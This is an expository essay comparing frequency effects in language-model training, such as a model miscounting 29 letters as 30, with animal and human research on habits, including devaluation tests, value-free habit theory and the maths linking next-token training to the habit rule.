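# Training-frequency effects in language models and the repetition theory of habit

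## What are training-frequency effects, and what is a habit?

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, called its training text. A training-frequency effect is the dependence of a model's answers on how often things occurred in that text. For example, models tend to be more accurate when the correct answer is a word, number or sentence that was common or probable in their training text.

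For example, in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to count the letters in a list. It answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29. The number 30 occurs much more often in ordinary text than 29 does. A program that always answered 30 would give the same two answers, so the researchers also tested lists of every length from 1 to 100, and accuracy again followed how common the correct number was.

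The error is odd because counting is a deterministic task, where a fixed rule applied to the input gives exactly one correct answer. What people usually say is a good guide for filling a gap in a half-heard sentence, but it has no bearing on the number of letters in a list.

### How a model learns from text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model works through a large corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. This target comes from the text itself, not from anyone marking tokens as good or bad.

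Many models are then trained further. In reward training, people or programs score the model's own outputs, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. McCoy and colleagues analyse only the prediction of text. They leave out later training because pretraining is much longer, and they conjecture that it therefore does more to shape what a model is basically like.

### Four ways for an answer to be common

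The statement that 30 is "more common" than 29 can mean several things. An invented corpus of 100 lines shows how they differ.

| Line | Copies |
|---|---|
| The film lasts 30 minutes. | 60 |
| The walk lasts 20 minutes. | 25 |
| In a leap year February has 29 days. | 12 |
| Count the letters in kkkk: 4. | 3 |

An item's exposure count is the number of times it occurred in the training text. Here, the number 30 has an exposure count of 60, and the number 29 has a count of 12.

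Output probability is how likely a piece of text is as ordinary language, without considering the task it is produced for. For a single number, this is roughly its share of the numbers in the corpus. Since 30 makes up 60 of the 100 numbers in the toy corpus, its output probability is about 60%. McCoy and colleagues estimated how common numbers are in much this way, using the first billion words of C4, a large collection of web text. Output probability is different from exposure count, however. Printing the toy corpus twice would double the exposure count of 30 to 120 but leave its output probability unchanged. Sentences with the same exposure count can also have different output probabilities. "The walk lasts 30 minutes" and "Minutes walk the 30 lasts" both have an exposure count of zero, but anyone who knew the corpus would call the first far more likely. Most longer sentences never occur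 in the corpus, so counting them is no use for estimating their probabilities. McCoy and colleagues instead used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate the probabilities of sentences.

Probability given the context is how likely text is to follow the words before it. In the toy corpus, "In a leap year February has" is always followed by 29, although 30 is five times as common overall. Pretraining teaches a model to estimate this probability, so a model that predicted 30 there would be doing badly at its training task.

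Task frequency is how often examples of a kind of task appear in the training text, whatever their answers are. Letter counting takes up 3 of the 100 lines. The differences can be very large in real text. McCoy and colleagues found 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order in C4 and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. A model may do badly at a task because it was trained on few examples of it or because the right answer is an unusual piece of text, and a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which.

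Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus has to count 29 letters. Exposure count and output probability are both five times higher for 30 than for 29. Probability given the context is harder to determine, because no line in the corpus contains a list of 29 letters. A predictor that had learned the rule from the three counting lines would put nearly all its probability on 29. One that had learned only part of the rule would have to assign the remaining probability some other way, and the most common number is an obvious candidate. It matters a good deal whether favouring that number is a habit or just a reasonable guess under uncertainty.

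### How psychologists tell a habit from a goal

Goal-directed behaviour is action that an animal or person chooses because of the outcome they expect and how much they currently value it. A habit is a response that a situation triggers without any weighing of the outcome. The two can look identical from the outside. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food or because being in that box triggers the pressing, and it gets fed either way.

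Outcome devaluation is the standard way to tell habits from goal-directed actions. Researchers make the outcome worthless after training, then check whether the animal continues the action that used to produce it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Researchers can produce such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Finally,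 the rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

Sickness might make rats sluggish, so the control rats also had an aversion, but to something other than the food they earned by pressing. The test was run without food because a rat that still received it could learn, press by press, that the lever now led to something nasty. Without food, a rat could change its behaviour only by combining two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls, and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength. These rats had therefore been pressing to get the food, so the classic experiment demonstrates goal-directed behaviour.

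*Stimulus control of habits* reports the opposite result, which is what a habit produces. Rats learned which of two levers to press for each signal. Some then received lithium chloride paired with their sucrose pellets and came to eat fewer pellets than rats that received ordinary salt. When pressing produced no pellets, both groups still pressed the appropriate lever to a similar extent. The rats with the aversion began to press less than the others only when pressing produced pellets again.

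Goal-directed behaviour usually becomes habit through long practice, but the number of repetitions isn't the only factor. According to Bouton, rats that press freely for long sessions can form a habit after about 360 pairings of press and food. When his group rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, the rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 pairings. A habit did form when the rats could earn food during every tone, but not when they could earn it during only half of the tones, even with the total number of pairings controlled. Bouton's explanation is that animals attend less to an action when its reward is predictable.

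The devaluation test also has a weakness, because it detects a habit by a lack of change in behavior. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that inadequate devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. If a rat still values the food a little, it may keep pressing in order to get it.

Contingency degradation is a different test. It leaves the outcome as good as ever, but the outcome stops depending on the action. In *Controlling one's world*, for example, marmosets worked for two kinds of juice, and then one kind began to arrive free as well. A marmoset that works for the sake of the juice should slack off on the action that earns what it now gets for nothing. A simple measure of the dependence is

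ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

When ΔP = 0, the action makes no difference to the outcome. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tested a negative ΔP in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Their participants pressed keys for coins over three days. During training, pressing brought coins with probability 0.6 and holding still brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, holding still brought coins with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and pressing reduced the chance of getting coins. One response had received four times as much training as the other. In the first of three experiments, pressing fell from 0.88 to 0.36 responses a second for the less trained response and from 0.90 to 0.38 for the more trained one. The extra training had no detectable effect in this experiment or the other two. Habits are surprisingly hard to induce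 in people in a laboratory, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing them to machines.

### Reward and repetition

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed two laws of learning that suggest how a habit forms. The law of effect is that a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation when satisfaction follows it, and less firmly when discomfort does. The law of exercise is that this bond also grows stronger the more often the animal has made the response in that situation, and the more vigorous and prolonged those occasions were. Under this second law, repeating an action can build a habit even without reward.

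Thorndike attached the condition "other things being equal" to both laws. In ordinary life they seldom are equal, because animals repeat rewarded actions, and an action rewarded a thousand times has also been performed at least a thousand times. He did allow that an indifferent response that an animal makes often may become more closely connected with a situation than a satisfying response that it makes rarely.

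According to the encyclopedia entry *Edward Thorndike*, Thorndike declared in 1929 that his early theory had been wrong, and he came to reject the law of exercise completely after finding that practice alone did not strengthen a connection. The idea has since returned. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) had 70 people steer a figure around a grid to collect a target number of points, with targets that kept shifting so that no one route stayed best. A model that combined reward-seeking with a bias towards often-repeated routes explained their choices best. The experimenters had encouraged repetition by marking out a default route, and they say they were not testing habit formation. Still, the result is some evidence that repetition itself makes people more likely to choose an action again.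 Value-free habit theory builds on the same idea, with a formal model in which habit strength grows with past performance, regardless of the reward that followed.

Reward can also produce stubborn behaviour. Suppose a rat stores a cached value for pressing the lever in this box, a single number that estimates how much reward pressing has brought, and acts on it without working out afresh what pressing leads to. If the food turns bad while the rat is away from the lever, the number stays high and the rat keeps pressing. A rat with a value-free habit would do the same, so the devaluation test doesn't distinguish the two. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, distinguish them by what the learner stores, which is a record of past reward in the first case and only a link from cue to response in the second. Separating them experimentally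 requires changing how often an action occurs while reward stays fixed, or changing reward while frequency stays fixed.

A model that answers 30 when there are 29 letters may be showing something like a value-free habit, and whether it is affects how to correct the error. If reward maintains the behaviour, low scores for the wrong count should be enough to change it. But if repetition maintains it, the model has to practise another response enough to outweigh the old one. Wanting a different result may do little in the meantime. Melnikoff and colleagues cite figures on which about 70% of smokers say they want to quit but fewer than one in ten succeed each year, and they note that people blame habit for much of this failure. Relearning may not be the only remedy, at least for rats. Bouton reviews experiments in which a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward restored goal-directed behaviour,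 which suggests that the habit had suppressed it without erasing it.

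## What does value-free habit theory claim, and how well is it supported?

Value-free habit theory claims that people and animals become more likely to do something in a given situation simply because they have often done it there before. Reward matters only indirectly, by affecting which actions they take. There is fairly good evidence that repetition alone biases choices. It is much less clear that repetition alone can make behaviour so inflexible that, for example, a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

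The idea goes back to Thorndike's law of exercise, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig made it precise in *Habits without values* (2019) with a computational model, a set of equations that generates simulated choices to compare with those of real animals. The model has a habit system that tracks past choices, a goal-directed system that estimates the outcome of each action, and an arbiter, a rule that sets how much influence each system gets.

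### How a habit grows

The habit system assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each situation. This number is the habit strength. After every choice, the strength of the chosen action moves toward 1 by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and the strengths of the other available actions move toward 0 by the same fraction of theirs. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

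H(s, chosen) ← H(s, chosen) + α × (1 − H(s, chosen))

H(s, other) ← H(s, other) + α × (0 − H(s, other))

Here s is the situation and α is the fraction, also known as the learning rate. Reward doesn't appear in either line.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a rat presses a lever at every opportunity, starting with a habit strength of 0. The first press raises the strength to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, raising it to 0.19. After n presses the strength is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it is 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.88 after 20. The first ten presses add almost three times as much as the next ten.

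Now suppose the rat presses on 70% of occasions and grooms itself on the rest. Each press adds 0.1 × (1 − H) and each bout of grooming takes away 0.1 × H. On average, the gains and losses cancel out when 0.7 × (1 − H) = 0.3 × H, which gives H = 0.7. The strength keeps changing, because a run of presses raises it and a run of grooming lowers it, but it is usually within about 0.1 of 0.7.

Habit strength is therefore a weighted share of past choices in the situation. The latest choice has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. If a rat pressed 1,000 times and then groomed 20 times in a row, pressing would still make up 98% of its lifetime choices, but the habit strength of pressing would be only 0.12.

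The theory doesn't fix the value of α, which determines how fast the influence of past behavior fades. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use 0.04 in their simulations. They report that Miller and colleagues used much smaller values, such as 0.001, with which a habit needs about 6,000 trials to reach full strength. At 0.001, the rat that pressed 1,000 times and groomed 20 times would still have a strength of 0.62 for pressing. Zhang and colleagues also note that habit strength in the theory grows quickly at first and then more slowly, which agrees with how people's reports of their own habit strength change over time.

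### How habits and goals share control

A habit system on its own would be a poor guide to action, because it could strengthen a useless action that got ahead by luck just as easily as a useful one. Models of this kind usually turn strengths into choices with a softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × H), where H is the action's strength. The larger β is, the more closely choices follow differences in strength. If two actions have strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 and β is 5, the stronger one has a probability of 0.88. Choosing it 88% of the time pulls its strength up toward 0.88, which makes it more probable still, and the simulated animal eventually chooses it about 99% of the time.

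The goal-directed system prevents this by learning which actions bring reward. In Miller, Ludvig and colleagues' *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a chapter that explains the model in prose, the habit system counts every past action, whichever system produced it. An animal may first choose an action for its results and then, having chosen it often enough in the same situation, do it out of habit. Leaving out scaling constants, the pull toward each action is

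pull(a) = w × value(a) + (1 − w) × H(s, a)

where w is the weight on the goal-directed system. Suppose that action A has a habit strength of 0.9 but no longer earns anything, while action B has a strength of 0.1 and is worth 0.5. With w at 0.6, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.34, so the old habit narrowly wins. With w at 0.8, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.42.

The arbiter sets w. Zhang and colleagues describe it as giving control to whichever system distinguishes more sharply between the available actions. The goal-directed system gains weight when some actions lead to outcomes much more reliably than others, and the habit system gains weight when some actions are much more habitual than others. This helps explain why the timing of rewards affects how fast habits form, a finding the 2019 model reproduces. If food becomes available only at intervals, however fast the rat presses, extra presses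 earn it very little. The goal-directed system then distinguishes only weakly between pressing and not pressing, so habit takes over sooner.

The chapter illustrates the model with a simulated reversal. Action A brings reward with probability 0.5 and action B never does, and after 1,000 trials these probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon assigns B a higher value, but habit strength remains higher for A until the simulated animal has chosen B consistently for a long time. The weight on the goal-directed system falls during training and rises again after the swap.

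Zhang and colleagues simulated a different reversal task, in which behaviour took over 100 trials to change with habit learning and about 30 without it. There was still a delay without habit learning because it takes time to discover that the rewards have changed. Slow change alone therefore does not show that behaviour is habitual.

### How a cached value differs

The simplest rule for updating a cached value (V), the stored estimate of past reward, looks very similar to the habit rule:

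V(s, chosen) ← V(s, chosen) + α × (r − V(s, chosen))

where r is 1 if reward followed and 0 if it didn't. The values of the other actions stay as they were. If every press brings food, r is always 1 and the cached value of pressing grows exactly as its habit strength does. The two come apart only when some presses go unrewarded or the rat does something else.

| What the rat does (α = 0.1, both numbers start at 0) | Habit strength of pressing | Cached value of pressing |
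|---|---|---|
| 20 presses, food every time | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses, food 30% of the time | 0.88 | about 0.26 |
| 20 presses, no food | 0.88 | 0 |
| 20 presses with food every time, then 20 choices of another action | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The third row is the clearest test, because only the value-free theory allows a tendency to grow where there has never been any reward. In the last row, a cached value survives disuse, whereas a habit strength declines whenever the animal does something else in the same situation.

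Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also use evidence from the brain to argue against identifying habits with cached values. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on clearly separable circuits. But cached values and the value estimates that come from planning ahead involve largely overlapping circuits, most of which goal-directed behaviour needs. The chapter therefore puts both kinds of value on the goal-directed side.

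The chapter also describes another division, proposed by Friston and colleagues, that is based on beliefs about the state of the world. A simulated animal in a T-shaped maze first visits a cue that shows which arm holds the reward. Once it is sure that the reward stays in one place, it can go straight there, and it acquires this habit by tracking its own past moves. Habits have no values attached in this account either, so it resembles the value-free theory more than it competes with it.

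### Five predictions

Later sections test language models against five predictions of the theory.

1. Habit strength rises with repetition and then levels off.
2. Reward adds nothing once repetition is matched. Two actions that an animal has performed equally often in the same situation should be equally habitual, even if one paid much better.
3. What counts is an action's share of the choices in the same situation. Five hundred repetitions make a weaker habit if the animal did something else there on another 500 occasions.
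4. The response survives devaluation of its outcome.
5. The response shows most when deliberate control is weak or time is short.

Prediction 2 can distinguish the theories, but predictions 1 and 4 can't, because a cached value also rises and levels off under steady reward and can also survive devaluation.

Prediction 5 fits habit theory in general better than it fits these equations. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) say habit memory has two defining features, rapid activation of a specific response and resistance to change. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2019 model implies the same decision time whether habit or goal is in control. They propose an alternative in which preferences for each response build up until one reaches a threshold. Habit strength determines where each preference starts, and goals determine how fast it builds up. A response with a habit strength of 0.88 starts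 88% of the way to the threshold, which leaves goals little time to influence the choice. This version needs no arbiter, which they count as an advantage because there is still little neurophysiological evidence that the brain has one.

Prediction 3 already has some support from rats. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats to make two responses for two kinds of food during the same period. Even after extensive training, the rats remained sensitive to which food the experimenters had devalued. If habit strength depended only on the number of repetitions, both responses should have become strong habits. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of the experiment, neither response's habit strength rose far above 0.5, because every choice of one response weakened the other. A simpler explanation may be that the rats had good reason to keep thinking about what each response produced, because they had to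 tell two foods apart.

### Repetition without reward

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues designed two tasks to separate the effects of repetition from those of reward. The study was a Registered Report, a format that limits selective reporting because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have any results.

In the Reward Pairs task, the researchers independently varied how much each option was worth and how often participants chose it in training, then tested participants without reward. In the Unrewarded Habit task, instructions determined how often participants chose each option, and they never received an external reward. Participants trained for several days and responded under time pressure, because earlier work suggested that habits are hard to detect when people have time to think. The more often participants had chosen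 an option in training, the stronger the habit was at test. Nebe and colleagues conclude that habits may arise without external reinforcement.

This is the most direct human evidence for predictions 1 and 2, but it has limits. The researchers looked for habits in choices, response times, ratings and the parameters of computational models, where the task allowed. They treated a positive result on any one measure as enough to support the hypothesis, which is a fairly generous standard. Following an instruction correctly may also be satisfying in itself, so a task with no external reward may still be rewarding.

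Nebe and colleagues raise the deeper problem that repeatedly choosing an option may make it seem better, so frequency could influence behaviour by changing value. People sometimes come to value a thing more after choosing it, and some studies find this even when people don't see the outcome of their choice. If frequency works this way, repetition would matter without reward, as the theory claims, but habits would not be value-free.

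### A teaching signal in the mouse brain

Under the habit rule, the amount by which a strength changes depends on the gap between what the animal did and how strongly its past behaviour predicted it. The rule therefore implies that the brain computes this gap, called the action prediction error. For the chosen action it is 1 − H, so in the rat example it is 1 at the first press, 0.35 after ten presses and 0.12 after twenty. Some dopamine cells are known to signal its counterpart, the reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

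In *Action prediction error*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for such a signal in mice. The preprint is from 2024, and the final version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. A mouse started each trial at a central port, heard a burst of low or high tones, and went to a port on the left or right. The pitch determined which port gave water. The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions.

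Silencing this region with a drug made trained mice worse at the task, while silencing another part of the striatum had no significant effect. When the researchers destroyed the region's dopamine supply in other mice, those mice learned more slowly and never performed as well, but they moved between the ports as quickly as before. This suggests dopamine in this region supports learning and not just movement.

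The researchers then compared dopamine levels in the tail of the striatum (nine mice) with those in the ventral striatum (seven mice), an area known for reward signals. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when water came and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, it hardly responded to either event. It rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, including on trials without the sound. The signal also shrank as the mice learned, as a prediction error should when an action becomes more predictable. When the researchers manipulated the signal directly, the mice became biased toward repeating what they had done before.

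These experiments are strong evidence that a brain can learn from its own actions by something like the habit rule. But in both the modelling and the experiments, action prediction errors alone could not support reward-guided learning. They helped to stabilise associations already being learned from reward. This limit is expected, given the runaway loop in the simulated habit system, which strengthens whatever the animal happens to do most.

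Greenstreet and colleagues also mention that such a system might be useful because storing the usual action for each situation takes less memory than storing the value of every action available in it.

### When reward and repetition disagree

Two recent studies used computational models to look for a repetition bias in people who were also trying to earn rewards. In the grid task of Legler and colleagues, participants had six seconds to plan and make four moves on each of 320 trials. The model converts the number of times a person has used each route into a prior probability, then multiplies it by a term for how rewarding the route should be now. For instance, a familiar route with a prior of 0.6 and a reward term of 0.3 scores 0.18, while a more rewarding but unfamiliar route with a prior of 0.2 and a reward term of 0.5 scores 0.10.

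People differed considerably in how strong this bias was. But they also had some sensible reasons to repeat themselves. The default route never earned less than about half of the maximum, and in half of the blocks it came with a one-in-four chance of a bonus that no other route offered. Afterwards, 22 of the 70 participants said they had deliberately taken the default route when it came close enough to the target and searched for another when it didn't. The experiment didn't prevent that kind of shortcut, so the researchers had to separate it statistically from a true effect of repetition.

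*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) sets repetition against reward more directly. Sixty people saw a target appear in one of four places and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating series of 12 positions, but participants weren't told this. Each person went through the series about 280 times over two days. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants could respond to either. One earned a point with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and participants knew which locations were more likely to earn a point. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next in the series, so the practised key was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

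In the habit part of the model, a key's repetition value was the number of times it had followed the previous two presses, divided by the number of times any key had followed those two. If one key had come next on 45 out of 50 occasions, its repetition value was 0.9. A basic text predictor that counts three-word sequences does the same calculation. Models in which the habit's influence depended on the number of repetitions explained the choices better than models with a constant habit strength, in line with prediction 1. However, the ratio weights every occasion since the start of the experiment equally, and the model of Legler and colleagues also counts past choices. Both studies support an influence of repetition, but neither tests whether it fades according to the habit rule.

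The results on prediction 5 are less straightforward. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that goals can't overrule a habitual response within about 600 milliseconds. Yet participants in Wagner and colleagues' study, who had no more time than that, suppressed the habit when it pointed to the worse option and used it when it pointed to the better one. In a separate analysis of choices and reaction times, people started out biased toward the practised response when habit and goal agreed, which partly fits the head start that Zhang and colleagues propose. Habit evidently doesn't take complete control under a deadline. People can learn when a habit is likely to mislead them and adjust very quickly.

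### Why are habits so hard to produce in people?

If repetition builds habits, then extra training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. According to Nebe and colleagues, only one laboratory study had produced habits in people by overtraining, and two studies with larger samples failed to replicate it. Zhang and colleagues cite de Wit and colleagues (2018) for failed replications in humans. In the experiments of Molinero and colleagues, fourfold differences in training also had no detectable effect. At least one paper, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), reports success, using a task where people respond freely instead of waiting for separate trials.

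In defense of the theory, Nebe and colleagues argue that the classic tests are so conspicuous that participants notice the change and start to think about what they are doing, and that training is usually too short. The equations support the second point. If α is 0.001, 300 repetitions produce a habit strength of only 0.26. The tests can also miss an existing habit because a large, obvious drop in an outcome's value can cause the arbiter to shift weight to the goal-directed system.

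These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because almost any failure to find a habit could be due to slow learning or to a successful intervention by the goal-directed system. Cases where habit formation depends on reward even though repetition stays the same would challenge the theory more. Bouton's rats come close to this, because the same number of rewarded presses produced a habit only when the reward was predictable. The habit rule doesn't distinguish between predictable and unpredictable rewards, so advocates would have to explain the difference through the arbiter or through the unrewarded responses that the rats also made.

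Prediction 4 also needs qualification. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue that people or animals associate with an outcome prompts them to perform the action that produces it. Weak devaluation of the outcome, such as letting them eat their fill, did not affect these responses, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. Cued responses may therefore still be sensitive to large losses of value. This is only indirect evidence about habits that involve no outcome, because the cues in these experiments were linked to outcomes.

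Wood and colleagues reanalyzed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else, such as driving to an old address after moving house. They found that habitual responses become active regardless of a person's goals, which gives some support to prediction 4 without relying on a devaluation test. They also found that people can carry out habitual responses in the service of a goal, so acting on a habit and pursuing a goal aren't mutually exclusive. For example, a driver can take the usual road out of habit when it is also the fastest one.

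Different measures of habit also do not agree with one another. Nebe and colleagues gave participants six tasks that are supposed to measure habits: the two new ones, two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task, and a task that measures reliance on cached values. If all six measured the same tendency, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. The researchers found no evidence of this, and no association between the tasks and questionnaires about habits in daily life.

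The value-free theory predicts some of this. If cached values aren't habits, a measure of cached values shouldn't correlate with a measure of repetition. But under the theory, habit strength also makes people insensitive to devaluation, so scores on the frequency tasks should have correlated with scores on the devaluation tasks. The tasks may measure individual differences too imprecisely for any correlation to show, or a preference for frequent responses and an insensitivity to devaluation may be different things. Until someone settles this, evidence that people favour what they have often done doesn't show that they will keep doing it after it has become pointless.

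### Repetition or the most recent occasion?

In *The Law of Recency*, Giesen, Schmidt and Rothermund (2020) offer a rival explanation for the effect of frequency itself. They propose that people store each pairing of a situation and a response as a separate episode in memory. When the situation returns, people retrieve the latest episode and tend to repeat that response. On this account, a frequent response seems stronger only because it is more likely to have been the last one.

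In their experiments, participants pressed a key to report the colour of a printed word. The word's meaning was irrelevant, but each word appeared more often in two of the four colours than in the other two. The ratio was 2 to 1 in the first experiment, with 30 people, and 4 to 1 in the second, with 40. There were no rewards for particular responses. People answered faster when a word appeared in one of its frequent colours, by 6 milliseconds in the first experiment and 9 in the second. So far this looks like a small habit due to repetition.

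At a ratio of 4 to 1, though, a word in one of its frequent colours had a 40% chance of having last appeared in that same colour, compared with 10% for a word in a rare colour. The researchers therefore compared trials by whether the word had required the same response the last time it appeared. In the first experiment, people took 480 milliseconds on average when the response was the same and 548 when it was different. Once the analysis took this into account, frequency no longer had a significant effect in either experiment. Bayes factors, which measure how well the data fit one hypothesis relative to another, favoured no effect of frequency by about 7 to 1 in both.

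In how it weights past responses, the recency account is the extreme case of the habit rule, which already gives recent choices more weight. If α is 1, the last response in a situation gets a strength of 1 and every other response gets 0, so only the latest occasion matters. The two accounts still differ on forgetting. Giesen and colleagues found that the influence of the last response to a word disappeared after five or six trials, even though the trials in between involved other words. The habit rule can't produce this forgetting because it changes the strengths for a situation only when that situation occurs.

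However, the recency account has trouble explaining gradual growth in habit strength. If only the latest episode mattered, a response should be about as strong after one performance as after a hundred. That doesn't fit people's reports of habits that build up slowly, or the better performance of repetition-dependent models in Wagner and colleagues' study. Giesen and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes retrieve an earlier episode instead of the last one, in which case overall frequency would matter again. Their sessions lasted only 25 minutes and used deliberately weak differences in frequency, so they are better evidence about how a response tendency begins than about what maintains it after months of practice.

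## Does next-word training strengthen outputs by the same rule?

In the simplest case, next-word training strengthens outputs by nearly the same rule as habit. When a token occurs, training raises its score in proportion to how far the model was from expecting it, and the habit rule strengthens a chosen action in the same way. Neither rule has a term for what the text or the action achieved. The match is looser for real language models, which learn from other people's writing and don't keep a separate record for each context.

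### A language model that is only a table

Imagine a language model that consists of one large table. Each row stands for a context, meaning the exact words so far, and each column stands for a token that could come next. The cells hold scores, which can be any number. To make a prediction, the model looks up the row for the current context and turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, here with β equal to 1:

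p(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Tokens with equal scores get equal probabilities, and a token whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The loss measures how bad a prediction was. In next-word training, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of that token, 0.69 if it gave the token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training then moves every score in the direction that reduces the loss, with larger changes to the scores that affect the loss more.

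To see how far each score moves, take the logarithm of the softmax rule:

log p(token that occurred) = its score − log(sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Suppose we raise the score of the token that occurred by a tiny amount. The first term rises by that amount and the second rises by p times that amount, so the log probability rises at a rate of 1 − p. If we raise the score of some other token instead, only the second term changes, and the log probability falls at a rate equal to that other token's p. This gives the update:

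score(token that occurred) ← score + η × (1 − p)

score(any other token) ← score + η × (0 − p)

Here η is the step size, and p in each line is the probability of the token whose score is changing. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the same formula for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to predict the next token in example answers. Pretraining uses the same loss, so the formula holds there too.

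In the habit rule, the bracket is 1 minus the strength for the chosen action and 0 minus the strength for each of the others. If we replace strength with probability and α with η, the brackets are the same as those in the next-word training rule. For the token that occurred, the bracket also corresponds to the action prediction error in the mouse experiments.

### Seeing the same token twice

Suppose only two tokens, "hot" and "empty", can follow "The kettle is". Both scores start at 0, so each token has a probability of 0.5. The step size is 1, and the next token in the training text is "hot".

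The score of "hot" rises by 1 − 0.5, to 0.5, and the score of "empty" falls to −0.5. The scores are now 1 apart, which gives "hot" a probability of 0.73. If "hot" appears again, the error is 0.27, so the scores move to 0.77 and −0.77 and the probability becomes 0.82. The first occurrence raised the probability by 0.23 and the second by 0.09.

For comparison, we can start a habit strength at 0.5 and choose α so that the first repetition has the same effect.

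| Times "hot" has occurred, or the action has been performed | Probability of "hot" (η = 1) | Habit strength (α = 0.462) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Both columns rise and level off, but the habit strength gets close to 1 much sooner. The habit rule changes the strength directly, so each repetition removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Next-word training changes a score, and as a token becomes more probable, its score must rise further to add the same amount of probability. In this example, doubling the number of sightings eventually only about halves the remaining gap.

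One contrary example can undo much of this learning. If "empty" appears after ten examples of "hot", the probability of "hot" drops from 0.95 to 0.75. Habit strength would fall from 0.999 to 0.54 after one different action. Both step sizes used here are unrealistically large, and with small ones a single exception has little effect.

### Where the two rules settle

Now suppose "hot" follows this context 70% of the time and "empty" follows it 30% of the time. The average change in the score of "hot" is

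η × (0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × (0 − p)) = η × (0.7 − p)

which is zero when p is 0.7. A rat that presses a lever on 70% of occasions ends up with an average habit strength of 0.7 for the same reason. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) covers the case with any number of tokens. For a single context with free scores, next-word training reduces a standard measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true ones, and this distance is zero only when they are equal.

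The same paper finds that if k tokens are equally likely to come next, learning their probabilities takes about k times longer in the early stages than learning a single certain token. A language model should therefore be especially slow to learn contexts with many possible continuations. The habit rule predicts no such slowdown, because an action performed on a fifth of occasions gets halfway to its final strength of 0.2, on average, as quickly as one performed every time gets halfway to 1.

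In the habit model that Ger and colleagues describe, a softmax rule turns a strength of 0.7 into a probability of choice, whereas the table's 0.7 is already a probability of output. Users can raise that probability by lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax rule applies. For example, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested their models at a temperature of 0.7 in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. At that temperature, a token with a probability of 0.7 against a single rival appears 77% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the more common token would appear almost every time.

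### In what sense is the rule value-free?

The next-word update is value-free in the same sense as the habit rule. It depends only on which token came next and the probabilities the model had assigned, not on whether the sentence was true, persuaded anyone or harmed its writer.

Suppose a corpus contains the line "Count the letters in kkkk: 4" once and the same line with the wrong answer, 5, three times. A table of next-word scores trained on these lines will settle at a probability of 0.75 for 5, because training raises the score of each line's answer by the same formula, whether or not the answer is correct, and three of the four lines end in 5.

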